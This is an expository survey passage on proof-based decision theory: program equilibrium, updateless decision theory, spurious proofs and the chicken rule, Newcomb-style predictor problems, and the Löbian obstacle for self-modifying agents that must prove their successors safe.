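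Suppose two programs cooperate with each other, and player 1 switches to an indistinguishable program that defects. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates. Player 1 now gets 3 instead of 2, so the original pair was not an equilibrium. For example, if players can only test each other's programs on a fixed set of inputs, and the real input is not in that set, a program can pass every test and still defect in the real game.

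Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments on intermediate cases with the eight-program library. They constructed beliefs that assign higher probabilities to programs similar to the actual opponent. The behavioural version measures similarity by how often two programs act alike against the library, and the syntactic version by how few edits turn one program's code into the other's.

Transparency is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that is removed, on average, by drawing one program at random from the belief. It ranges from 0 for no information to 1 for complete identification. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits, so a transparency of 0.48 means the draw removes about 1.44 bits.

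The table shows the lowest transparency, in steps of 0.01, at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists:

| Caution α | Behavioural beliefs | Syntactic beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With behavioural beliefs and a caution of 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of behavioural transparency where they keep cycling among CUPOD, DUPOC, EBot and TitForTatBot.

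At a caution of 1, cooperation requires complete transparency because the beliefs are constructed to give every program in the library, including DefectBot, some probability until they identify the opponent exactly. Until then, the total probability of cooperative opponents stays below 1.

These thresholds depend on the default assumption about undecided pairings. If the proofs do fit, full cooperation still appears at high transparency. At higher levels of caution, it also appears in separate ranges of low transparency, so there is no single threshold.

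The thresholds also depend on how the programs use their beliefs. Each program is more similar to itself than to any other, because no two of the eight have the same code or, under the default assumption, act the same way against the whole library. The actual opponent is therefore the most probable candidate at any transparency above 0. A program that considered only the most probable candidate could respond as if it had read the opponent's source code. The adapted programs cannot do this, because they only add up probabilities.

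## An agent that chooses its own action by proof

FairBot and the other programs described so far use proofs to predict an opponent, then follow a fixed rule such as "cooperate if there is a proof of cooperation". An agent can also use proofs to compare its own actions. It reads the source code of its whole situation, proves what each action would earn, and takes the best one. But the agent's own code is part of the situation, so what the agent proves about an action's payoff can depend on whether it will take that action.

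### Newcomb's problem as a program

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the player chooses, a reliable predictor puts the million in the opaque box if it predicts one-boxing, and leaves the box empty otherwise.

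Kocurek describes the two standard answers in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. Causal decision theory judges an action by what it would cause. It recommends two-boxing, because the player can no longer change what is in the opaque box and taking both boxes earns $1,000 more either way. Evidential decision theory judges an action by how good an outcome it is evidence for. It recommends one-boxing, because one-boxing is strong evidence that the opaque box contains the million.

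*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out that the two answers conflict even when the predictor is imperfect. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, but the argument for two-boxing is unchanged.

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev wrote the problem as a program, using an idea he had worked out with Vladimir Nesov. Here A is the agent's program, which returns 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing:

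```
def U():
    # the prediction
    if A() == 1:
        opaque = 1000000
    else:
        opaque = 0
    # the choice
    if A() == 1:
        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + 1000
```

The predictor is always right because it runs the agent's own code. The agent has the source code of both U and A. It can't run U to see what happens, because U would run A, which would run U again, without end.

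The argument for two-boxing keeps the prediction fixed while the choice varies. That is impossible in this program because the same code produces both, so U can return only $1,000,000 or $1,000.

### Choosing by proof

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 to handle such problems. A UDT agent chooses a policy, a rule that gives an action for each thing it might observe. It compares policies by the expected payoff of each, supposing that its own algorithm always follows that policy.

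Slepnev's version replaces expectations with proofs. When there is nothing to observe, a policy is just an action, and the agent works as follows:

1. For each action a, look for an amount u such that PA proves "A() = a → U() = u".
2. Take the action with the highest amount.

In Newcomb's problem the proofs take a few lines. If A() = 1, the first half of U puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box and the second half returns it. If A() = 2, the first half leaves the box empty and the second half returns $1,000. The agent compares the two amounts, takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

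Neither proof requires analyzing A's code, and nobody has to tell the agent which parts of the world contain its code. If the predictor used a differently written program that PA could prove equivalent to A, the agent could still derive the same two statements.

### The five-and-ten problem

This method can fail on a much easier problem. Suppose the agent has to choose between a $5 note and a $10 note:

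```
def U():
    if A() == 5:
        return 5
    else:
        return 10
```

PA easily proves "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5" and "if the agent takes $10, it gets $10". But if the agent takes $5, then "if the agent takes $10, it gets nothing" is also true, because its "if" part is false. If PA can prove that the agent takes $5, it can prove this statement too, and an agent that finds that proof first will take the $5 instead of the $10.

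Benson-Tilsen showed in *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014) that this can cause harm, because Löb's theorem can supply the proof PA first needs, that the agent makes the wrong choice. Suppose the agent tries possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It tries $5 first for the $5 note and $0 first for the $10 note. Let φ be "the agent takes $5".

1. Suppose φ has a proof.
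2. Then "the agent does not take $10" has a proof, and so does "if the agent takes $10, it gets $0".
3. The agent tries $0 first for the $10 note, so it records $0.
4. It tries $5 first for the $5 note, and this payoff is provable, so it records $5.
5. The agent prefers $5 to $0, so it takes $5, and φ is true.
6. PA can carry out steps 1 to 5, so it proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ.

So the agent takes the $5 note because it has proved that the $10 note would earn it nothing. The proof is valid and PA is sound, so the statement is true, but only because the agent doesn't take the $10 note. Such a proof is called spurious. DIMCID's defection against CooperateBot also relied on a spurious proof.

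The mirror-image argument, that the agent takes $10, fails at step 3. To show that the agent records $10 for the $10 note, PA would have to prove that the statement about $0 is unprovable in PA, and PA cannot prove this of any statement.

This example depends on an odd search order, but *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) shows that the problem is more general. In that paper's example, the agent receives proofs from a separate program, checks that each one is valid, and takes an action if a valid proof shows that it is best. The separate program looks only for a proof that taking $5 is best, meaning that it earns $5 and any other action earns at most $5. If such a proof exists, the agent receives it and takes $5, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the proof does exist, so checking proofs for validity does not prevent the problem.

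The post credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs were a problem for UDT, and describes how one could arise by accident. Suppose U has to do a long calculation before it pays out the $10. A genuine proof that $10 is better must deal with this calculation, but the spurious proof can ignore it. A search that favours actions with short proofs may therefore find the spurious one first. If the long calculation ended in a payoff of $0 instead, the same agent would choose correctly, but still because of the spurious proof.

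### Taking any action the agent provably won't take

Nesov's repair is to add a step at the beginning:

1. If PA proves "A() ≠ a" for some action a, take action a immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find an amount u such that PA proves "A() = a → U() = u".
3. Take the action with the highest amount.

Step 1 is known as playing chicken with the universe, or the chicken rule. If PA is sound, the rule never triggers, because triggering it would make the agent do something PA had proved it would not do. But including the rule in the code rules out spurious proofs. Suppose PA proved "if the agent takes $10, it gets $0". PA also proves "if the agent takes $10, it gets $10". Together these imply that the agent does not take $10. The agent would find this proof in step 1 and take $10, so PA would have proved something false. A sound system therefore proves only the second statement, and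 the agent takes the $10 note.

The same argument shows that the agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. The only payoffs PA can prove are $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both.

The rule resembles AntiBot's, which was designed to cause difficulties, but here it makes the agent's action unpredictable to PA so that the agent can reason properly about each of its options.

In step 1, the agent has to establish that no proof exists, but if none exists, an unlimited search would never end. Slepnev therefore gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program halts, and so whether any statement has a proof.

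The oracle solves a second problem. If an ordinary program halts, PA can prove what it returns, so PA can also prove every misleading "if" statement about the actions it doesn't take. PA can't trace an oracle's answers like this, so the agent's choice can remain unprovable. Slepnev wanted to define what it means for an action to be best, and the oracle lets him do this without an arbitrary limit on proof length. The agent takes whichever action PA proves to be best, if there is one.

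A real program could limit the length of its proofs instead. Suppose it considers proofs of up to k symbols when it looks for payoffs, and up to 3k symbols when it applies the chicken rule. A spurious proof and a genuine proof about the same action, each of at most k symbols, combine into a proof of little more than 2k symbols that the agent won't take that action. For large k, the agent would find this proof in step 1. Spurious proofs still exist, but they are longer than k symbols, so the agent doesn't use them.

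Benson-Tilsen shows that an agent can get the same effect from its search order. If there is a highest possible payoff, the agent can try that payoff first for every action. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, PA would also prove that taking it yields the highest payoff. When payoffs can be arbitrarily large, there is no highest payoff to try first. Benson-Tilsen proves that no search order then guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs turn out to be, unless it does something equivalent to the chicken rule.

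Benson-Tilsen is still not satisfied with the rule, because the agent seems to sabotage its knowledge of itself. It is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own source code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that use probabilities. The obvious version, "take any action that has probability 0", may only raise the action's probability from zero to something infinitely small.

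### The modal version and its optimality result

Modal UDT is a version of UDT that works like the modal agents in an earlier case. It goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst and, for each payoff, through the actions in order. It takes the first action for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get this payoff". If it finds no proof for any combination, it takes a default action.

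One can calculate what modal UDT does on a chain of worlds, where everything is provable at world 0. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the agent considers the $5 note first:

| | World 0 | World 1 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Note taken | $5 | $10 |
| Payoff | $5 | $10 |

At world 0 the agent can prove that taking the $5 note earns $10, so it takes that note and gets $5. The statement is therefore false at world 0, so it is not provable at world 1. There the agent instead proves the true statement that taking the $10 note earns $10, and it takes the $10 note at world 1 and every later world. Trying the best payoff first has the same effect as the chicken rule.

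A decision problem is fair if PA proves that the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes. For every fair problem that can be written in modal form, modal UDT with a sound and strong enough proof system gets the best payoff available to any agent.

To see why, suppose we add a true axiom that states what each action earns. The agent can then prove what the best action earns. It can't find a proof that some action earns more, because it would take that action and earn less, making the proven statement false, and a sound system proves only true statements. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* explains that the added axiom is unnecessary, because PA+n is strong enough for any particular fair problem if n is large enough.

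*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an example where PA alone is too weak. Action 1 earns $10 if PA is consistent and $0 if it isn't. Action 2 earns $5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that this earns $10, and action 2 otherwise.

PA is consistent, so action 1 would earn $10. But PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets $0":

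1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then PA proves that action 1 earns $10.
2. PA can also prove that the agent found this proof and took action 1, so PA proves that the agent gets $10.
3. The agent gets $10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, and action 1 earns $0.

The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets $5. If it used PA+1, it would take action 1 and get $10.

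This example also counts against a natural test for spurious proofs. Readers of Slepnev's 2011 post had suggested rejecting an "if" statement when the shortest way to prove it is to prove that its "if" part is false. Slepnev replied that changing the proof system could make some proofs longer than others, so the test would depend on accidental details. Here, PA can't prove that the agent won't take action 1, but it still has a short proof of a misleading statement about what action 1 would earn.

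The optimality result is also limited because no single version of modal UDT is best on every fair problem. For any version, someone can write a problem that pays $5 to agents that act as that version does and $10 to agents that act differently. That version gets $5, while a very simple agent gets $10. A version with a stronger proof system can also get $10, but someone can write a similar problem for the stronger version.

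The result also fails when the payoff depends on what can be proved about the agent. Suppose one problem pays only if PA proves that the agent chooses X, and another pays only if PA proves that it chooses Y. An agent that always chooses the required action succeeds in either problem alone, but no modal agent succeeds in both. An action is provable only if the agent takes it at every world, and at world 0, where everything is provable, a modal agent takes the same action in both problems.

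*PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT* shows that even an agent that uses a stronger system for each successive search can do worse than one that always takes the same action when the environment predicts the agent by proof.

### Supposing what is logically impossible

A deterministic program has only one possible output on a given input. Asking what would have happened if it had returned something else means supposing something logically impossible, such as that 7 is not prime. Philosophers call statements about such suppositions counterpossibles. Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that decision theory needs an account of them.

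Soares and Fallenstein begin with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. Causal decision theory assumes that the other agent cooperates with some fixed probability p. With Howard's payoffs, cooperating then earns 2p on average and defecting earns 2p + 1, so the theory recommends defection and both agents get 1. But the agents are certain to act alike. Soares and Fallenstein think it is a mistake to change one agent's action while holding the other's fixed. They would instead suppose that the algorithm's output changes everywhere it runs, so that cooperation earns 2 and defection earns 1. Many decision theorists still regard defecting against a copy as rational, because neither agent's action affects the other's.

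If we accept the argument, we need a way to work out what else would change if an algorithm returned a different output. Soares and Fallenstein consider two methods.

One approach is to draw a diagram of causes and effects that includes the algorithm itself, with arrows to everything that depends on it. Whoever draws the diagram must recognise the same algorithm when it appears in another programming language or in deliberately obscure code. The diagram must also cover looser connections, such as an opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, or one that relies on an imperfect model of the agent. There is no general rule for how a change to one algorithm should affect the others.

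The other is proof-based UDT, where the proofs do this work. Soares and Fallenstein accept the halting oracle, because they want a definition of a good decision and not a practical program. They have other objections:

- The method works only if there is a proof that some action leads to a good outcome. There may be none if the environment involves chance, or if other agents are searching for proofs about what the UDT agent will do.
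- It can give wrong answers about other programs. Suppose an agent can choose High, Med or Low, which earn 3, 2 and 1, and its code always returns Low. PA proves that this agent never chooses Med, so PA also proves "if it chooses Med, it gets 3". If UDT considers Med before High, it will identify Med as the agent's best option. UDT avoids this mistake when it analyses itself, but a satisfactory account of "what would happen if" should work for any program.
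- An agent that uses probabilities would have to calculate its expected payoff given that it takes some action. If it is certain that it won't take the action, this means conditioning on an event of probability 0, which the usual rules leave undefined.

Part of the first objection had already been acknowledged in the discussion of Slepnev's 2011 post. Two copies of the agent with the same payoffs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but there was no comparable result for players with different payoffs.

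Soares and Fallenstein are not sure that a satisfactory general method exists. Others doubt that decision theory needs one. Schwarz discusses functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT developed by Yudkowsky and Soares. He asks why its agents have to suppose a mathematical falsehood. An agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who one-boxes", which could be true, since some agents do one-box.

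Kocurek similarly argues that people usually don't know exactly which algorithm produces their decisions, so they can consistently suppose that their algorithm, whatever it is, recommends one-boxing. The supposition is impossible only for an agent that is certain which algorithm it runs. Kocurek grants that artificial agents with access to their source code may have this certainty, and every agent in this case has it. For such agents, Kocurek argues that philosophers already have several workable accounts of counterpossibles. One treats an impossible supposition as a temporary change in what its words mean. It remains open which account is best and how an agent should choose among the many possible reinterpretations.

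In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski described the problem as "mostly settled" if some of the mathematics worked out, but he had not developed a detailed theory.

### Agent simulates predictor

In Slepnev's program, the predictor runs the agent's code. A predictor could instead search for a proof of what the agent will do. The result then depends on how well the agent and the predictor can reason about each other.

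*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) compares two situations. In both, the predictor searches until it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes or a proof that it two-boxes, and fills the opaque box only if it finds a proof of one-boxing. The agent looks for a proof that some action earns $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the action in the first such proof it finds. Either the agent or the predictor uses PA and can search without limit, and the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but considers only proofs up to length N. ZFC is stronger than PA and can prove that PA is sound.

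Suppose the agent uses ZFC and the predictor uses PA. The agent's search is finite, so PA can prove what the agent does by following its run. ZFC can prove that PA can do this and that PA proves nothing false about the agent. So for large N, the agent has a short proof that the box is full if and only if it one-boxes. It finds no proof that it can get $1,001,000, but it finds a proof that one-boxing earns $1,000,000, so it takes one box and gets the million.

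Now suppose they swap systems:

1. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can prove how it ends. The agent can therefore prove what is in the opaque box.
2. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both boxes earns $1,001,000. The agent looks for this payoff first, so it takes both boxes.
3. If the box is empty, PA proves that taking both boxes earns $1,000. The agent can't have a proof that an action earns more, because it would take that action and the proved statement would be false. So it takes both boxes.
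4. ZFC can prove steps 1 to 3 quickly, because it proves that PA is sound. The predictor finds this proof and leaves the box empty.

The agent gets $1,000, although a program that always one-boxes would get $1,000,000. This problem is known as agent simulates predictor. The agent loses because it can work out what the predictor did and treats the prediction as something its choice can't affect. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* obtains the same two results when the agent and the predictor both have unlimited searches of different strengths.

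If both use PA without limit, neither can rely on the other. We can evaluate this on the chain of worlds, with a predictor that fills the box if and only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes, and an agent that considers one-boxing first:

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes taken | one | both | both | one | default |
| Opaque box | full | full | empty | empty | empty |
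| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 or $1,000 |

By world 4, every statement of the form "if I take this action, I get this payoff" has been false at some lower world. None is provable, so the agent takes its default action and finds the box empty.

A commenter on the 2015 post suggests that two-boxing may be correct when the agent can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent, since the agent then has no guarantee that the predictions are reliable. But the commenter still finds the reasoning worrying, because PA proves that one-boxing earns $0. If the agent were merely uncertain about the predictor, PA should prove nothing about what one-boxing earns.

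The same disadvantage can appear in an ordinary game. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses one that Slepnev described in 2011, in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to at most 10, each player receives the number they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. A human who knows this can write 9, because the agent will foresee it and write 1, its best reply. If the agent were certain to write 5 whatever the human did, the human's best choice would also be 5.

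### Choosing a policy before computing the prediction

One answer is to go back to choosing policies. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* illustrates this with a blackmail case. A researcher who can predict an agent's behaviour has a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. The researcher will release it only if sure that the agent will then pay $100 million to stop it. Once the virus is out, paying costs the agent less than refusing. But an agent with a policy of never paying loses nothing, because the researcher predicts the refusal and never releases the virus.

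The agent in Newcomb's problem can treat its own calculation of the prediction like the blackmailer's message. It chooses a policy before doing the calculation and keeps to that policy whatever the result.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) describes one way to do this with a logical inductor, whose probabilities for mathematical statements improve as it runs. An agent with n steps of computing time runs for, say, log n steps and then chooses a policy for using everything it will learn later. It doesn't yet know whether the box is full, but it expects the predictor to fill the box for agents with a one-boxing policy, so it chooses one. The predictor has enough time to work out which policy the agent chose, so it fills the box. The method also solves the five-and-ten problem, because the agent sometimes tries a policy at random and learns what each note is worth.

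It is hard to say when the agent should choose its policy. If it chooses too early, its beliefs are poor and it may commit itself to a foolish one, but if it chooses too late, it already knows what is in the box. Demski has no principle for finding the right moment, and calls the method a dirty trick that provides little insight.

In later comments on the post, Richard Ngo suggested adding an intermediate stage, in which an early set of beliefs decides how to use a later set to choose the action. Martín Soto replied that extra stages give some protection, but the earliest one can still make silly decisions. Soto argued that no general solution is possible, because an agent would have to know in advance which facts it is better off ignoring, and it can't know that without thinking about them.

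Policy selection also seems to fail on a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge. But if it crosses as one of its random experiments, a troll blows up the bridge and it gets 0. Demski sketches an argument that the agent will learn never to cross on purpose:

1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing earns 0.
2. Then it will cross only as an experiment.
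3. The troll blows up the bridge in every experiment, so crossing does earn 0.
4. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing earns 0.

This is another spurious proof, even though the agent now uses probabilities and experiments. Choosing the policy earlier only delays the problem, because an agent with more computing time will eventually find the proof. Paul Christiano doubted that the argument would work if the agent's initial beliefs strongly favoured crossing. Demski thought it probably would, but agreed that someone should check it more thoroughly.

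Another response is that two-boxing is not a mistake. *Coherent care* discusses Daniel Herrmann's view that UDT and the older theories answer different questions, because UDT looks for the best policy and the older theories look for the best action. On this view, an agent that finds the opaque box empty can be right to take both boxes, even though a policy of one-boxing would have been better. However, the agent's designer has to decide whether its code should look for the best policy or the best action.

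### Limiting which proofs count

An agent can also ignore long proofs. When the agent simulates the predictor, its proof about what is in the box is very long, because it follows the predictor's whole search. If the agent considers only much shorter proofs, it can't prove whether the box is full. Its own run also becomes short enough for the predictor to follow, so there can be a short proof that the agent's choice determines what is in the box. The agent is then in much the same position as the one that used ZFC and got the million.

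This works only if the agent can also prove that the predictor is reliable. PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so an agent that uses PA can't rule out that the predictor will find a proof of the wrong answer first. The agent needs stronger axioms as well as a lower limit.

The limit is also hard to set. It must be high enough to allow genuine proofs about payoffs but too low to allow a simulation of the predictor, and this range is different for each problem. Slepnev objected to an earlier version of UDT because its length limit was a "magic constant" that the world program didn't determine. The agent might prove that acting on long proofs will leave it with only $1,000, but that wouldn't help by itself, because the algorithm has no step for disregarding a proof it has already found.

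A low limit can also make the agent worse at problems that involve no prediction. If U needs a long calculation to determine what an action earns, the genuine proof may exceed the limit, and the agent then takes its default action.

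## An agent that must prove its successor safe before handing over

The agents in the previous case choose between actions such as taking one box or two. An agent could also start a second program and let it make all later decisions. To do this, an agent that acts only on proofs must prove something about a program that has not run yet.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve successors very similar to themselves, including in their goals. They called these tiling agents because the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. They had in mind AI systems that rewrite or replace their own code.

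An agent that must prove its successor safe has to rely on some general fact about the successor, such as that it acts only on proofs, because the agent can't work out everything the successor will do. Soares and Fallenstein explain in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014) that if an agent could check its successor's choice in every situation, it would already know everything the successor was going to do, so the successor would be no smarter than the agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge.

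### The obstacle

Suppose a program controls a computer and must keep a certain file intact. Its successor works as follows, where T is a proof system such as PA:

```
def Successor(situation):
    for a in possible_actions(situation):
        if T proves "a leaves the file intact":
            return a
    return shut_down
```

The first agent follows the same rule, and one of its possible actions is to start Successor. It has to decide before it knows what situation Successor will face. Let Safe(a) be the statement "a leaves the file intact". The agent reasons as follows:

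1. Apart from shutting down, which is harmless, Successor takes an action a only if T proves Safe(a). The agent can read this in Successor's code, so it can prove "if Successor takes a, then □Safe(a)".
2. To approve the handover, the agent must prove "if Successor takes a, then Safe(a)" for every action a that Successor might take.
3. To get from step 1 to step 2, it needs □Safe(a) → Safe(a). In words, if T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
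4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T already proves safe.

The agent can easily prove that deleting the file is unsafe. But to prove that Successor won't delete it, the agent must prove that T has no proof of "deleting the file leaves the file intact". Like PA, T can't prove that any statement lacks a proof in its own system. So the agent can't rule out that Successor will take even the most obviously forbidden action, although Successor follows the same rule as the agent.

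Adding □φ → φ to T as an axiom for every φ doesn't solve the problem. An agent that uses the resulting stronger system can trust a successor that uses T, but not one that uses the same stronger system. If a system had such axioms about its own proofs, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every φ, including the statement that deleting the file is safe.

The problem affects even an agent that doesn't want to change, because its own program running tomorrow is also a successor. *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this the AI suicide problem. An agent with a strict safety requirement can't prove that it will be safe in the future, so it prefers to destroy itself.

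### Why the same theorem helps FairBot

When two FairBots meet, finding a proof that they cooperate makes them cooperate, so their code supplies the □φ → φ that Löb's theorem needs. A proof that deleting the file is safe doesn't make deleting it safe, so the agent would have to assume □φ → φ without support from the code.

*A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes a chain of agents in which Löb's theorem sometimes does help. Each agent can quit, continue the chain or explode, and chooses by looking for proofs about its payoffs in a fixed order. In some orders, a proof that the agents will continue leads them to continue, so by the theorem such a proof exists. But if an agent has to consider exploding before it reaches a correct statement about continuing, the argument fails. The post concludes that this is not a robust basis for trusting successors.

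The difficulty can also arise between agents that exist at the same time. Ramana Kumar (2017), in *Formal Methods for Reflective Reasoning*, notes that an agent may need to rely on more powerful peers as well as more powerful successors. FairBot avoids the problem because it only needs to prove that its opponent cooperates, not that its opponent's beliefs are true.

### Successors with weaker proof systems

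The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Suppose the successor uses PA and the agent uses PA+1. If an action eventually changed the file, PA could prove this by following the computer's run up to that moment. So if PA also proved that the action was safe, PA would be inconsistent. The extra axiom of PA+1 rules this out, so the agent can prove that every action its successor takes is safe.

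The successor can't do the same for another program that uses PA. In general, an agent that uses PA+n can approve a successor that uses PA+(n − 1), so a chain that starts with PA+3 allows three handovers and ends with a program that uses PA. Each successor may be faster and better informed than the one before, but its axioms are weaker.

A large enough starting n makes the chain as long as one likes, and a reviewer of MIRI's research suggested this as an easy solution. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, replied that MIRI's aim was to understand why the best available models of abstract reasoning fail when a reasoner considers itself, not to get such agents running. A large n hides that failure without explaining it. Still, the reviewer's solution seems good enough for an engineer who needs a fixed number of updates.

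Proof budgets may not remove the descent. An agent with a large enough budget can prove that no contradiction has a proof of at most k symbols, and so prove that a successor with budget k won't approve deleting the file. It is an open question whether the agent can do this when its own budget is also about k, and the same question left several of DUPOC's games undecided.

### Endless chains and procrastination

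Herreshoff's method, known as Marcello's waterfall, avoids running out of proof systems by using an endless sequence of them, in which an agent that uses one system can trust a successor that uses the next.

This leads to the procrastination paradox. Suppose the goal is to press a button at least once. Today's agent can press it or leave the job to tomorrow's agent. It can prove that tomorrow's agent will achieve the goal, so leaving the job also counts as a way to achieve it. Every later agent reasons the same way, so no agent ever presses the button. A finite chain of agents doesn't have this problem, because its last member has no successor to rely on.

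According to *Vingean Reflection*, a modified version called the consistency waterfall avoids the paradox. But in both versions an agent can't trust an exact copy of itself. It has to move to the next system at every step, so it would want to rewrite itself whenever it examined its own code.

### Self-replacing software in HOL

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented another solution, model polymorphism, in HOL4, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic (HOL). Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version.

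In a simple design, the system accepts an update only after checking that it leaves the replacement mechanism unchanged and comes with a proof that it is safe until the next replacement. People then have to verify only once that the mechanism accepts only valid proofs and that valid proofs have true conclusions. If an update may also change the mechanism, its proof has to cover whatever the new mechanism might accept, so the design faces the same obstacle again.

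Fallenstein and Kumar first wrote software that produces theorems of the form "if HOL proves φ, then φ". HOL can't prove all of these by itself, so the theorems assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable size that can't be reached by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. A collection of this size can hold a universe of sets in which HOL's axioms are true, so everything HOL proves is true there. The software builds this universe so that φ means the same inside it as outside, and HOL4 checks that the meanings match. The software has about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proof.

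The software can produce such a theorem even when φ is false. The theorem then guarantees that φ has no proof in HOL, which is what the agent needed in order to delete the file.

These theorems cover only one handover. The proof of φ may use HOL's ordinary axioms but not the assumption about the cardinal. If the proof assumes one inaccessible cardinal, the theorem must assume two, one larger than the other. The assumptions therefore get weaker with each handover, as they do from PA+n to PA+(n − 1).

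Model polymorphism avoids fixing the number of cardinals in advance. Let L(t) be the assumption that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. Every version of the operating system can use the same rule, which is to install version v only if HOL proves

for every t, if L(t), then v is safe for t updates

Here "safe for t updates" covers v itself and every version that could follow it within t updates. Suppose people have verified the original version apart from its replacement mechanism, and want to show that it is safe for three updates:

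1. Assume L(3), and suppose the original version installs v. Then HOL proves the statement above.
2. L(3) provides a universe in which HOL's axioms and L(2) are both true.
3. The proved statement is true in that universe, so v is safe for two updates. Because the universe matches the world outside it, v really is safe for two updates.
4. Installing v used up one update, so the original version is safe for three.

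The argument uses up one cardinal, but v also has one fewer update to cover. The same reasoning works for every number of updates, and v's own proof can apply it to the version after v.

In exchange, one has to assume L(t) for every t. Standard set theory, if consistent, can't prove this. Fallenstein and Kumar note that one can construct a model where it holds by assuming a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger kind of infinity that set theorists sometimes assume. Anyone who doubts the assumption has less reason to trust the updates.

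The method also lets an agent trust copies of itself only partially, because the trust covers their future decisions but not the decision the agent is making now. Yudkowsky objected that such an agent still wants to modify its successors, but only in the way that the passage of time modifies them anyway.

Fallenstein and Kumar did not build the operating system. A reviewer for the foundation Open Philanthropy pointed out that the paper had no case study and apparently no proof checker that could run inside HOL, and Soares agreed. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that the most important unexpected difficulty came from HOL's polymorphism, its use of statements with variables that stand for types. For example, φ can't mention the type that contains the universe of sets, because that type would then have to fit inside itself.

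The Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* lists a recommended grant of $36,750 to Kumar for the next step. His team set out to implement model polymorphism for toy agents in Botworld, a simulated world where robots can build and inspect other robots. The institute says existing software had too little support for self-reference to make this easy. Soares wrote in 2016 that progress was slow because HOL needed more development.

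### Weaker kinds of trust

Some tasks don't require proof that a successor's conclusions are true. Fallenstein and Kumar describe Milawa, a theorem prover that can replace its entire proof checker. The replacement requires a proof that the old checker could already prove everything the new one accepts. This condition concerns what the two checkers can prove, not whether it is true, so Löb's theorem is no obstacle. The new checker can be faster, but it can't prove anything the old one couldn't.

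An agent needs more than this, because it has to act on what its successor proves. *Vingean Reflection* gives the example of an agent that proves φ, writes φ in a notebook and deletes the proof to save memory. When the agent reads the note a week later, it can infer that it must have proved φ, which is □φ, but it can't conclude φ from that.

The mathematician Nik Weaver proposed letting the agent act on □φ, □□φ and so on as if it had proved φ. The agent never asserts □φ → φ, so it doesn't run into Löb's theorem. This solves the notebook problem but not the original one. The agent can prove that its successor will have a proof of safety with some number of boxes in front, but it can't prove how many.

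For the same reason, the agent can't learn from a copy of itself. Suppose it faces a difficult decision and sees a copy in the same situation take an action after a long calculation. The agent knows that the copy acts only on proofs, and could save time by doing the same thing, but it can't prove that the action is safe. A commenter thought the agent was right not to imitate the copy. Otherwise, the commenter argued, someone could tell the agent that it was about to take a harmful action, and the agent would conclude that the action must be safe and take it. The post now specifies that the copy must have made the decision by itself.

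### Trust without certainty

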